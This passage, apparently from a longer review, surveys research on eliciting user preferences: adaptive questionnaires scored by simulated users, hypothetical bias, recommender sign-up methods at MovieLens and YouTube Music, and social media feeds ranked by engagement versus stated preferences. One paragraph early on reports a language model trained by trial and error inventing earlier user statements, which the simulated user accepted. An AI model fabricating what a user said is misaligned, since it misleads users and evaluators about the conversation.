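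Simulated users answered all the questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the replies and also scored how well each one fitted the user. The researchers set 0% as the score for a reply written with no knowledge of the user's preferences and 100% for one written with the full profile.

| Type of problem | No questions, average preferences | Five questions with CAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73% | 77% |
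| Mathematics | 74% | 80% |
| Social reasoning | 82% | 87% |
| Common sense | 72% | 78% |

Most of the benefit came from knowing what people usually want, and the five questions added only about four to six points. Five adaptive questions did as well as six random ones. This fits the results for simulated shoppers, where random questions did nearly as well as adaptive ones once the researchers could draw on other people's answers. Similarly, Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives of patients near death predicted the patients' wishes no better than a general rule did.

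Learning the connections between preferences separately still worked much better than the main alternative. Bose and colleagues also trained a language model to ask questions by trial and error, rewarding it for the final score. This model has 8 billion parameters, while CAPE has about 12,000. The language model reached between 55% and 76%, and on three of the four kinds of problem it did worse than asking no questions. On mathematics problems, it learned to ask every user the same questions.

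These results are hard to apply to people because the users were simulated. The simulated users answered briefly and had fixed preferences. Bose and colleagues say they did not test noisy, inconsistent or changing preferences. The benchmark's creators had checked the simulated users against human judgements, but a program can still cooperate in ways that a person wouldn't. In one version, where the simulated user elaborated on every answer, the language model trained by trial and error began to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them.

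Other researchers have used a language model to write the questions as well. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) had GPT-4 propose questions about shopping and picked the one with the lowest expected entropy, but they also used GPT-4 to simulate the shopper.

### Answers with and without real stakes

Answering most intake questions wrongly carries no penalty, so people's stated choices can differ from their real ones, a gap called hypothetical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) compared the amounts people said they would pay with the amounts they or others paid when the same method involved real money. The median hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one, and in a few studies the gap was far larger.

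Real consequences can make conjoint analysis more accurate. For *Incentive-Aligned Conjoint Analysis* (2005), Ding, Grewal and Liechty ran an experiment with diners in a Chinese restaurant. Some made hypothetical choices between set meals, while others knew they might have to eat and pay for a meal they had chosen. The researchers later used these answers to predict which meal people would pick. They were right nearly half the time for diners who had faced real consequences and about a quarter of the time for the rest.

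Toubia and his colleagues offered the executives in their study a one-in-ten chance of a gift worth about $100 for finishing the questionnaire. The prize didn't depend on their choices, so it gave them no reason to answer accurately. In the DOSE survey, the computer picked two parts at random and paid people according to their choices in those parts. Participants earned about $9 on average, three times the usual amount. The researchers invited only people the survey company had paid before, so that they would believe the offer.

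When questions adapt, paying participants for their answers can give them a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who turns down a sure $3 in favour of a coin toss will probably see a larger sure amount next. A participant who worked this out could pretend to love risk to get better offers. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge this but think it matters little in practice, because a participant would have to understand the method and plan ahead within ten questions.

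Researchers also can't use incentives to test every kind of choice. They can serve a diner the meal he or she chose, but they can't make someone ill to find out whether that person would accept a ventilator.

### Whether risk attitudes are stable

Psychologists have found reasons to doubt the common view among economists that paid choices measure preferences better than self-reports. Frey and colleagues (2017) gave people many measures of risk-taking and repeated them months later. Self-reported attitudes to risk were more stable than behaviour in laboratory tasks. A single question such as "How willing are you to take risks, in general?" would therefore produce more consistent results over time than a set of paid gambles.

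The tasks may explain part of the difference. DOSE made paid choices look more stable by measuring them with less error, without changing what the choices were about. In *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, Schneider and Sutter (2026) suggest that measurement error may also help explain why studies disagree on whether people who avoid risk in experiments also avoid it in daily life.

Stable self-reports may also measure something other than the intended preference. *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation* (Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight datasets with about 13,000 participants who had rated themselves from 0 to 10 and made paid choices. The ratings and choices were only weakly related, even after the researchers corrected for random error. People's self-rated willingness to take risks was more closely related to how much money they gave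 away in another task than to their choices between lotteries. American states' rankings on self-rated risk tolerance were almost unrelated to their rankings on paid choices.

Some of the ratings may reflect habits in using the scale. People with low scores on a reasoning test were especially likely to pick 0, 5 or 10. Someone who picks the middle of the scale for every question will give very stable answers.

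These results don't make the paid lottery the true measure. Chapman and colleagues treat it as the standard because economists usually do, and they accept that self-ratings may capture something real. A climber who has changed careers twice may sincerely rate their willingness to take risks at 8 out of 10 and still refuse a coin toss for $10. If a financial adviser wants to know how the climber would react to a fall in the stock market, neither the rating nor the refusal is obviously the better guide.

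### What adaptive questions cannot repair

An early mistake does more harm in an adaptive questionnaire than in a fixed one, because it also affects which questions come next. Suppose the traveller cares most about refunds (C), but misreads "A or B?" and says yes. A method that trusts every answer then rules out C permanently. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, identified this weakness in the earlier geometric method and added an allowance for errors.

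If the agent allows for 10% wrong answers, C keeps a probability of 5% and can recover. Suppose the agent keeps asking the most informative question and the traveller makes no more mistakes. C rises to 32%, level with A and B, after two more answers, and to 82% after another two. Without the mistake, C would have reached 81% after only two questions. The mistake therefore adds three questions, which is a lot for a system that stops after five.

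This recovery also depends on the errors being independent. If the traveller thinks a question about price also covers refunds, they will misunderstand it every time, and the agent will count each repeated mistake as new evidence.

Better questions also can't make up for a wrong model of the person. For example, none of the four profiles describes a traveller who can't change planes in a certain country because they have no visa. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability that starts at zero, so the agent will settle on whichever of the four best fits that traveller's answers. As it does, its measured uncertainty will fall, and it will look increasingly confident about the wrong profile.

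Models of risk show how much can depend on such assumptions. Chapman and colleagues cite an earlier survey whose estimates of the median λ, the weight people give to losses relative to equal gains, ranged from 0.12 to 4.47 depending on how the researchers analysed the same data. At the low end, the typical person gives a loss about an eighth of the weight of an equal gain, and at the high end more than four times the weight.

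Researchers can partly check for this by fitting a different model to the same answers. Chapman and colleagues' main model predicted 88% of choices correctly, compared with 48% for a model in which participants judged each outcome against the money they had received at the start. But a questionnaire that adapts to one model may never include the question that would reveal that model's faults. For example, some people in the kidney interviews used thresholds, which a questionnaire built on weighted sums is not designed to detect.

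Inferring a user's preferences from other people's answers can also produce wrong guesses. CAPE infers that someone who dislikes a conversational tone probably wants formality, which is a sensible guess for most users but wrong for someone who just wants a short answer. Bose and colleagues recommend telling users when a reply relies on an inferred preference and letting them correct it.

Adaptive questionnaires also usually ask every question in the same form, so they would miss a conflict like the one Slovic found between gamblers' choices and the prices they named. A final open question, such as "Is there anything else the booking should take into account?", would give the traveller without a visa a chance to say so.

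## Sign-up questionnaires at MovieLens and YouTube Music

Questions are harder to design for a recommender system, a program that suggests films, songs or products to each user, because people can't rate a film they haven't seen. A shopper choosing between two cameras can do so from their descriptions.

Most recommenders use collaborative filtering, which finds the people whose ratings are most similar to a user's and suggests what those people liked. A new user has no ratings to compare, a problem known as a cold start. Many services therefore ask new users to rate or pick a few items, rather than showing everyone the same popular items and waiting for clicks. They can't ask for many, because people give up if signing up takes too long.

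*Getting to Know You* (Rashid, Albert and colleagues, 2002) points out that a food service learns little by asking people whether they like vanilla ice cream, because most do, and a travel service learns little by asking about Burkina Faso, because most people haven't been there. Other researchers had already suggested using information theory to choose the questions, but Rashid and colleagues also tested their strategies on people who were signing up. Researchers still compare new methods with versions of those strategies.

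### Films that few people had seen

The experiment took place on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota. New users saw pages of ten films until they had rated at least ten, on a scale from 1 to 5. Rashid and colleagues considered several ways to choose the films:

- **Random:** any film in the catalogue.
- **The old MovieLens method:** on each page, one film from a hand-picked list of popular ones and the rest at random.
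- **Popular:** the films with the most ratings first.
- **Highest entropy:** the films whose ratings were spread most evenly from 1 to 5.
- **Popularity times entropy:** the films with the highest product of the two.
- **Similar items:** once the user has rated something, other films that the same people tend to have rated.

Entropy, the measure of uncertainty that adaptive questionnaires try to reduce, proved unusable for choosing which films to ask new users to rate. In a pilot, two people each had to look through several hundred films before they found ten they could rate. The reason for using entropy was that ratings of a film people either love or hate separate users with different tastes, while a 4 for a film that almost everyone gives a 4 provides little information about the person who gave it.

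The entropy calculation ignored missing ratings, so it measured how informative a user's rating would be but not how likely the user was to be able to rate the film. It could also be badly wrong about obscure films. A film with only five ratings, one at each level, has the highest possible entropy (2.32 bits), although five ratings are very little evidence that it divides audiences.

Multiplying entropy by popularity corrects the first mistake:

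expected information = chance that the user has seen the film × entropy of its ratings

Suppose half of all users have seen a film whose ratings have an entropy of 1.5 bits. Asking a user about it yields 0.75 bits on average. If only 1% have seen a more divisive film, with an entropy of 2.2 bits, asking about that one yields 0.022 bits on average, so it would take about 34 such questions to learn as much.

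On MovieLens, popularity varied so much more than entropy that multiplying the two gave almost the same list as popularity alone. The researchers wanted entropy to count for more, so for the live test they replaced the number of ratings with its logarithm. With this change, a film with 10,000 ratings scores only twice as high as an equally divisive film with 100 ratings, instead of 100 times as high. The new score no longer estimated the expected information, and it favoured films that fewer people had seen.

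Over ten days, 351 new users signed up. The researchers asked them whether the site could use an experimental method to choose films, and assigned those who agreed to one of three strategies. Everyone else got the old method.

| Strategy | New users | Dropped out | Mean pages to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 91 | 10 (11%) | 1.9 |
| Similar items | 92 | 10 (11%) | 2.3 |
| Log popularity times entropy | 92 | 13 (14%) | 4.0 |
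| Old method | 76 | 16 (21%) | 7.0 |

When shown popular films, people could rate roughly half of them. With each of the other strategies, at least one person looked through more than 200 films before finding ten to rate. The similar-items strategy started slowly because it had no ratings to work from on the first page, but from the second page on, its users could rate more films per page than users of any other strategy.

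The page counts cover only the 302 people who finished and leave out the 49 who gave up. The old method lost the largest share of its users, so it probably looks better than it should. But its users had declined to take part in an experiment and may have been less patient from the start. Comparing the three new strategies with each other is fairer, and among these, users of the logarithm strategy did roughly twice as much work as those shown popular films.

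### More ratings without better predictions

Rashid and colleagues could count pages in the live test, but they had no good way to measure accuracy for people who had just signed up, so they used old data. They took 7,335 users with at least 200 ratings each, hid those ratings, and let each strategy "show" every user between 30 and 90 films. If the user had rated a film on the list, the program received that rating. It then predicted the user's other ratings, and the researchers calculated its average error.

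The similar-items strategy collected by far the most ratings, 57 per user, but its predictions were only about as accurate as those based on eight ratings of random films. Popularity times entropy gave the most accurate predictions, popularity alone came close, and entropy alone did very badly.

Rashid and colleagues explain the result with *Star Trek*. If a user has rated one film in the series, the strategy offers the others, and a fan will have seen them all and liked most of them. Those ratings are easy to collect, but each adds very little information because the program could have predicted it from the first one. None of them shows whether the fan likes comedies. Random films cover every genre, so even a few ratings can be useful. People also tend to watch films they expect to like (the average rating on MovieLens was close to 4), so a strategy that looks for films a user has seen will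 find few that the user disliked.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers tested accuracy. They excluded films that a strategy had already shown to the user. This removed the films that the similar-items strategy would have predicted best and left harder ones. The researchers also tested only people who had rated at least 200 films, who are hardly typical of new users.

Even a strategy that suits each new user may harm the service over time. Rashid and colleagues worried that asking only about popular films would bring those films still more ratings, until the site recommended little else. Asking about similar items could split users into small groups with few films in common, making their tastes harder to compare. They suggested mixing in a few random films, though this would require some extra effort from each user.

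MovieLens kept requiring 15 ratings for years before anyone checked whether new users needed to give so many. In 2014, GroupLens tested three common algorithms on old data, using only a few ratings from each new user. On most measures, even the best algorithm needed two or three ratings before it did better than recommending the films with the highest average rating. An algorithm based on similarities between films needed at least 13 before it predicted ratings more accurately than those averages did.

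A short questionnaire can therefore leave a user with worse recommendations than no questionnaire if the algorithm relies too heavily on a few answers. Bose and colleagues' results also suggest this, for simulated users whose average preferences were already a good guide. The most reliable of the three MovieLens algorithms also gave the least personalised recommendations.

### Choosing groups of films

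MovieLens's designers then stopped asking new users to rate individual films. GroupLens had found that rating 15 films took more than five minutes and that some people left before they reached the home page. In the new version, users choose between groups of films, each represented by three films and three descriptive tags. Someone who likes Disney animation can say so once instead of rating *Frozen*, *The Lion King* and *Bambi* separately.

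The site then assigns the new user the typical ratings of experienced users who like the same groups, so its existing algorithm can make recommendations right away.

The new process took less than half as long as the old one, and people in the study found their first list of recommendations more useful. Predictions of their ratings were slightly less accurate, because a choice between groups doesn't show whether someone rates generously or harshly.

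The loss of accuracy probably matters less than it sounds. Suppose two people would rank the same 100 films in the same order, but one rates every film a point lower. If the site predicts the generous rater's scores for both, it will be off by one point on every film for the harsh rater but still recommend the right films. Fifteen separate ratings would correct the predicted scores without changing the list. The sign-up process with the lower prediction error gave users less useful lists and took more than twice as long, so a comparison based on prediction error alone would have favored the wrong one.

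### Picking artists on YouTube Music

Music services have far too many songs to ask new users about each one, so YouTube Music, Google's streaming service, asks about artists. New users scroll through a page of artists, tap those they like, skip the rest and press "Done" whenever they want to stop. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) describe how they developed and tested different ways to choose the artists.

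The service represents each artist and each song as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it learns from people's listening. Artists with similar embeddings tend to appeal to the same people, so a liking for one artist also says something about songs by others. As the user picks and skips artists, the service changes which ones it shows next. One version scored each artist like this:

score = predicted chance that the user picks the artist + λ × gain in coverage

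Coverage is how much of the range of music the user has been asked about so far, and λ sets how much weight it gets. Suppose a user has picked two rock bands. A third rock band might have a 40% chance of being picked and a coverage gain of 0.1, while a jazz singer has a 35% chance and a gain of 0.8. If λ is 0.1, the band scores 0.41 and the singer 0.43, so the service shows the singer. If λ is 0.001, the service shows the band.

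Without the coverage term, the service might make the *Star Trek* mistake, collecting plenty of picks from a rock fan without finding out that the person also listens to jazz.

Hsu and colleagues compared several versions in live experiments. The first, tested with about 134,000 users, gave priority to artists the user was likely to pick. The number of picks changed by −0.8% (95% confidence interval −5.1% to +3.0%), so the version might have lowered or raised it. After the company launched this version, data from 500,000 users suggested that picks rose by about 1.2% and the number of artists shown fell by 0.8%. The rise in picks was within the margin of error, and the comparison was between periods before and after the launch, so other changes in users' behaviour could have affected it. A later version raised the share of displayed artists that users picked by 2.1% (confidence interval 0.2%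 to 3.9%).

They also tested three other values of λ against the 0.1 already in use. The effects on the number of picks ranged from −0.12% to +0.79%, and none was clearly different from zero. When the researchers split the experiment into three periods, the three values ranked in a different order in each.

Hsu and colleagues mainly wanted to replace some of these experiments with simulated users, which they trained on the records of real ones. The simulation put the three values of λ in the same order as the full experiment did for the number of picks, but not for the number of artists shown. A random order would match one time in six. The simulation did better with the version that favoured likely picks. It predicted that picks would rise by 1.4% and artists shown would fall by 1.0%, both close to the results after launch.

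All these live results concern what people did while signing up. More picks may mean that the service is learning more about a user, or only that it's showing obvious choices. In the old MovieLens data, the strategy that collected the most ratings did not make the best predictions. Researchers would need to follow people after sign-up to find out whether new questions led to better recommendations.

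### When the answers shape the evidence

Hsu and colleagues did look at later listening, though not to compare versions. They identified the artists each user listened to longest during the first weeks on the service, then measured how similar these were to the artists the user had picked or skipped at sign-up. The picked artists resembled the later favourites more closely than the skipped ones did, and users were more likely to have picked an artist the more it resembled their later favourites.

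The service used people's picks to choose the first songs it recommended, and people often play what a service recommends. The picks could therefore have produced some of the listening that seems to confirm them, which makes this weaker evidence that picks predict behaviour than it first appears.

Suppose a woman likes jazz and folk equally but picks only jazz artists at sign-up because they appear first, and the service then makes 80% of its recommendations jazz. If three-quarters of her listening comes from recommendations and the rest from searches split evenly between jazz and folk, 72.5% of what she plays will be jazz (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50%). Her picks will seem to have predicted her taste well, even though they reflected only the order of the artists on the screen.

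Hsu and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote, but argue that the influence of the first picks should fade over longer periods because people also search for music themselves and the service tries out other artists. That is plausible, but they don't report how the similarity changed from week to week. The influence could instead last, because the service may take the woman's jazz listening as new evidence that she likes jazz and recommend more of it.

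The data also leave out many people whose picks may have served them badly, because the comparison needs users who stayed long enough to build up a listening history. Someone who was recommended jazz they didn't want for weeks might have left. Skips are also hard to interpret, because a user may dislike the artist, have never heard of them or not have noticed them. The researchers assumed that users look at every artist on the screen in order, which they admit is a simplification. They used only data from mobile phones, where the assumption is more realistic because fewer artists fit on the screen.

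To test whether the picks reflect existing tastes, a service could ignore them for a small, randomly chosen group of new users and see whether those users still come to favour the artists they picked. An easier check would be to count only the artists that people searched for by name, although a search can also follow from an earlier recommendation. Companies have a reason to avoid the first test, because ignoring a new user's picks could make a poor first impression and each person signs up only once.

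The 2002 test on old MovieLens data avoided this problem because users had rated the films long before the researchers ran the strategies, so the choice of questions could not have changed the ratings. But MovieLens showed popular films more often, which gave people more chances to rate them. This bias may have made any strategy that asked about popular films look better than it was.

### Decision trees and questions about genres

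Recent methods make better use of "I don't know". *Pairwise and Attribute-Aware Decision Tree-Based Preference Elicitation for Cold-Start Recommendation* (Gharahighehi, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) builds on a questionnaire in which the next question depends on whether the person likes the artist, doesn't, or can't say. To choose a question, the program divides past users into these three groups for each artist it could ask about. It predicts that everyone in a group will give every other artist the group's average rating, and it picks the question with the smallest prediction errors.

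This avoids the problem that made the entropy strategy fail. Not knowing a famous rapper may be a clue to a person's taste, and the program can use it. The program also won't choose an obscure artist unless not knowing the artist is informative, because nearly everyone would fall into the same group and the predictions would hardly improve.

The researchers tested two additions on old ratings from 1,701 Yahoo! Music users. Asking about genres as well as artists gave better predictions early on, but asking only about artists worked better from the thirteenth round onwards. New users seldom want to answer that many questions, so it is better to start with genres.

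*When and How to Ask* (2026) describes a survey of 328 people who chose between possible replies from a recommender in eight imaginary conversations. In the early stages, most preferred questions about features, such as genre, to questions about particular items, but only 21% thought that questions about features would be enough in every situation. The survey recorded only which questions people preferred, so it doesn't show whether those questions are informative.

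The other addition simulated asking people which of two artists they preferred. Gharahighehi and colleagues inferred each answer from separate ratings out of 100. An artist rated 50 or more counted as preferred to one with a lower rating or none, and an artist with a low rating counted as preferred to one the person had never rated. Adding these inferred preferences also improved predictions. The researchers conclude that people give more informative answers when they compare artists than when they rate one at a time, although nobody in the study was asked to compare two artists.

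Real comparisons might give different results. Slovic's gamblers often chose one bet but put a higher price on the other, so a preference inferred from separate ratings isn't always the one people state when they see both options. The data also came only from people who had given at least 100 ratings. The researchers had no access to users and say a live test is still needed.

### Language models at sign-up

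A language model can ask about anything, without a fixed list of films or artists. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained one to ask general questions before specific ones. They took complete written profiles of MovieLens users and removed one piece of information at a time, starting with the most specific. For each piece, another model wrote a question whose answer would restore it. The model in training then learned to ask these questions in reverse, from genres to details such as special effects.

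The researchers tested it with simulated users who looked up their answers in the profiles. After at most ten questions, the researchers compared the profile the model had put together with the original. The ROUGE score, which measures how much the wording of two texts overlaps, rose from 0.40 before training to 0.68 afterwards.

This is a weak test of whether the model can find out what people want. A language model wrote the original profiles from people's film ratings, so the simulated users were repeating a summary that the real users may never have seen. The model being tested could also raise its score by learning which topics the profiles usually cover. A simulated user could answer a question about "visual style" by checking its profile, but a real person might not know whether they care about it.

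A system can still easily ask people about things they have no opinion on. Bose and colleagues describe eight simulated users who had different preferences but wanted help with the same medical problem. The language model trained by trial and error asked all of them the same first three questions. Each user answered four of its five questions by saying they had no strong preference, but the model didn't adapt its questions. Users in the study cared about only two to four features of a reply on average, much as most people have seen only a small part of a film catalogue.

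Before the first question, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, use a language model to estimate a new user's trade-offs, such as how much the person would pay to save an hour of travel. The program starts from that estimate and corrects it as the user makes choices. Across seven datasets, this made the first predictions 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than starting with no information. The estimate helped about as much as a survey of 6 to 40 earlier users, so it is most useful when a service is new and has few customers to learn from.

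Sign-up questionnaires have also become shorter. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes a system that learns which screen designs a new user likes from at most eight comparisons. The limit is meant to save users effort, and the system infers the rest from earlier users' preferences. Treating each answer as final is risky when there are so few.

*Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026) therefore treats sign-up answers as uncertain evidence. Each answer gets a weight, called its precision, and later behaviour can outweigh it. In the simplest case, the estimate of a preference is a weighted average:

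estimate = sum of (precision × value) / sum of precisions

Suppose a service estimates how much a listener likes jazz on a scale from −1 to +1, starting at 0 with a precision of 1. The listener gives jazz the top rating at sign-up, and the service counts that answer as +1 with a precision of 4, so the estimate rises to 4 / 5, or 0.8. If the listener then skips ten jazz songs, and each skip counts as −0.5 with a precision of 1, the estimate falls to (4 − 5) / 15, or about −0.07, and the service no longer assumes that the listener likes jazz.

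Later behaviour can correct a wrong answer only if it is separate evidence. If someone plays jazz mainly because the service recommended it after sign-up, the formula counts the original answer again with every song. For the woman who liked jazz and folk equally, the service's estimate would shift further towards jazz, and the uncertainty in that estimate would shrink.

Listeners may be able to break that loop if they can correct the service in their own words. Spotify now lets some paying subscribers describe what they want to hear next (Hypebot, *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want*, 2026). *Textual User Taste* (Damianou, 2026) describes a system that writes a profile of each listener's taste from their listening and any comments they give. Spotify has written such profiles for millions of people. The system responds well when listeners ask for more of something,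 but has trouble with short-term changes in taste and with negative requests. The trouble with negative requests is a serious gap, because someone whose first answers led to weeks of unwanted jazz would most likely want to tell the service to stop playing it.

A service can also skip the sign-up questions and ask people to check its guesses later. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), a language model summarised the interests of people on a video platform from what they had watched, and thousands of American users assessed the summaries in a survey. Over 80% of respondents said the summary matched their viewing very or extremely closely, but fewer (71%) were strongly interested in seeing more videos on the topic.

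## Social media feeds: what users say and what they click

Most social media feeds use what people view as evidence of what they want. Ranking software predicts which posts each user will click, like, share or linger over, and shows those first. These actions, known as engagement, give companies far more data than any sign-up questionnaire could. But engagement, like other revealed preferences, can be a misleading measure of what people want.

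### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love crisps, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who keeps refilling it could be making the guest worse off while trying to be kind.

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and views a feed one item at a time:

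1. The reflective self opens the app only if it expects the whole visit to be worthwhile.
2. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave.
3. Otherwise, the reflective self decides, and it leaves once it has had enough.

Four numbers determine what happens. While the reflective self is still interested, each item is worth v to it on average. W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. After each item, there is a chance q that the reflective self wants more and a chance p that the impulsive self carries on regardless. For a user who opens the app:

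- average items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)
- average welfare = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the reflective self wanted. The second covers the items the user views after those, which add nothing but still take up time.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the reflective self wants ten items on average. The company then makes its videos harder to stop watching without making them any better:

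| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self (p) | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Viewing almost doubles while welfare falls by 90%. In the last row, a visit would leave the user worse off than staying away, so the reflective self stops opening the app. A company that tracked only the length of visits would see them get steadily longer until the user suddenly quit.

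Better videos can produce the same viewing figures. If p stays at 0 but the videos hold the reflective self's interest for 14 items, the user views all 14 and has a welfare of 14. With p at 0.8, the user views the same number but has a welfare of only 6. Even a company that cares only about its users' welfare can't tell the two cases apart by the length of a visit.

Kleinberg and colleagues allow that compelling content can be good for users. If videos that are harder to stop watching are also more enjoyable, welfare can rise with engagement up to a point and then fall. They assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual preferences, but someone who enjoys an hour of silly videos after work might reasonably disagree. The model shows how people could watch more without being better off, but researchers need other evidence to find out whether this happens.

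### Ordering worthy films in advance

Online DVD rental offers some evidence, because customers ordered films days before deciding which to watch. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) studied 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company, over four months in 2006. Customers paid a flat monthly fee, with no late fees, and could keep up to three films at home. Each had a ranked list of films, and Quickflix sent the next available one whenever a film came back.

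The researchers had 145 Americans rate films both as something a person "should" watch and as something a person would "want" to watch. They used the ratings of 500 films to estimate scores for the whole catalogue from features such as genre and age. The wartime documentary *Kokoda Frontline* ranked as the worthiest film, and *Alien vs. Predator* was near the other end.

Customers kept worthy films longer. The researchers estimate that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half, or 17%, longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Customers also sometimes returned two films in the opposite order to the one they had requested. This happened in 13.3% of cases when the worthier film was first on the list and 11.3% when it was second.

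These effects are small compared with those in the Amsterdam snack experiment. When Milkman and colleagues analysed customers separately, only 55% tended to keep worthier films longer, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The records also show when customers returned a film, but not whether anyone had watched it.

Customers may have had a good reason to wait, such as saving a serious film for the right mood. In a separate survey of 121 people who had returned films out of order, 31% chose that explanation, while 64.5% said the lighter film had been more appealing at the time. The rental records are better evidence than these self-reports. As customers rented more films, the extra time they kept worthy ones shrank, which suggests that at least some of the delay was procrastination.

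Experienced customers did not order fewer worthy films, and their viewing seems to have moved closer to their orders. The orders therefore probably reflected something they wanted. If customers had ordered documentaries only to feel cultured, they might have stopped as they gained experience.

### The Twitter audit

Social media users rarely request posts in advance, but researchers can ask them about the posts a feed selects. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, to separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the person's choice of accounts.

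Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they described the emotions its author expressed and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also rated how far left or right it was and said whether it attacked the other side.

The table compares Twitter's ranking with the newest tweets. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings usually vary.

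| Outcome | Difference under Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the opposing side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wanting such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking to the newest tweets overall, but they liked the political tweets it chose less than the newest political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking than without it. Stated preferences therefore agreed weakly with time spent for tweets in general and conflicted with it for political tweets.

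Milli and colleagues next built a feed from what users said. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, −1 if the user didn't, and 0 if the user was indifferent, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about 20. Users were bound to approve of a feed selected by their own ratings, so its content is more informative than their approval. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisan and hostile content than the feed ranked by Twitter.

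However, the stated-preference feed was less partisan than Twitter's almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side. It also contained fewer attacks on the user's own side, but about as many on the other side. Users felt much the same about both sides after reading this feed as after reading Twitter's.

People can be as partisan when they reflect on a choice as when they act on impulse. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences showed people less content from their own racial or religious group. People may see favouring their own race as a bias to resist, but favouring their own party as a considered position.

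A small change in how ties were broken avoided much of the problem. Many tweets had the same score, and the researchers had ordered these at random. When they instead favoured tweets without hostility to the other side, hostile content fell sharply and users saw no more from their own side than in the other feeds. A company could therefore reduce hostility by choosing among posts that a user likes equally, without overriding anyone's stated preference.

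The audit covered only about 20 tweets per person, half of them selected for engagement, and polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. Each person rated tweets in a survey at one point in time, so the audit can't show how people would behave if they had the stated-preference feed every day.

### Six months with different feeds

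A larger experiment did change people's everyday feeds, but the researchers chose what to promote instead of asking users. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) to their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. The alternatives promoted material such as compassionate posts, reliable news, and posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 American election.

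On average, the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on social media (0.038 standard deviations), mainly because of the feeds that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes.

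The increase on X suggests that even a feed designed to hold people's attention may not hold it as well as it could. But a feed can improve political attitudes while users enjoy it a little less, so researchers can't assume that users want the content researchers consider healthier. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people who read most of their posts on a phone would have noticed less of a change.

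### "Are you satisfied with this video?"

Video companies have begun putting short questions in the feed and training their ranking systems on the answers. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen, as Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. Viewers can tap "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain" without stopping the video. The question appears only after they have watched seven seconds or half the video.

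The company asks viewers about roughly 0.5% of video views, and they respond less than 2% of the time, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. In ordinary training, data on clicks and viewing times would swamp so few answers.

Li and colleagues therefore added a separate part to the ranking model that learns only from the answers. It ranks videos that people called satisfying above those they called unsatisfying. As new answers arrive, another training step moves the main model, which still learns from behaviour, towards these rankings. The company can then estimate satisfaction for the views that nobody was asked about, which are the vast majority.

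In a seven-day test in two parts of the service, "Satisfied" responses rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and "Dissatisfied" responses fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Viewing time rose by about half a percent in both. The researchers interpret the extra viewing as lasting value to users, but a week is too short to show that. In the two-selves model, longer viewing could also mean the videos had become harder to stop watching.

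Their check on the question has a similar weakness. They found that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less than usual with the others, and took this as evidence that the answers were valid. But they asked the question because engagement is an unreliable guide to satisfaction, so agreement with engagement can't show that the answers correct its errors. People may also answer on impulse. Someone halfway through a gripping video could sincerely tap "Satisfied" and regret the evening an hour later.

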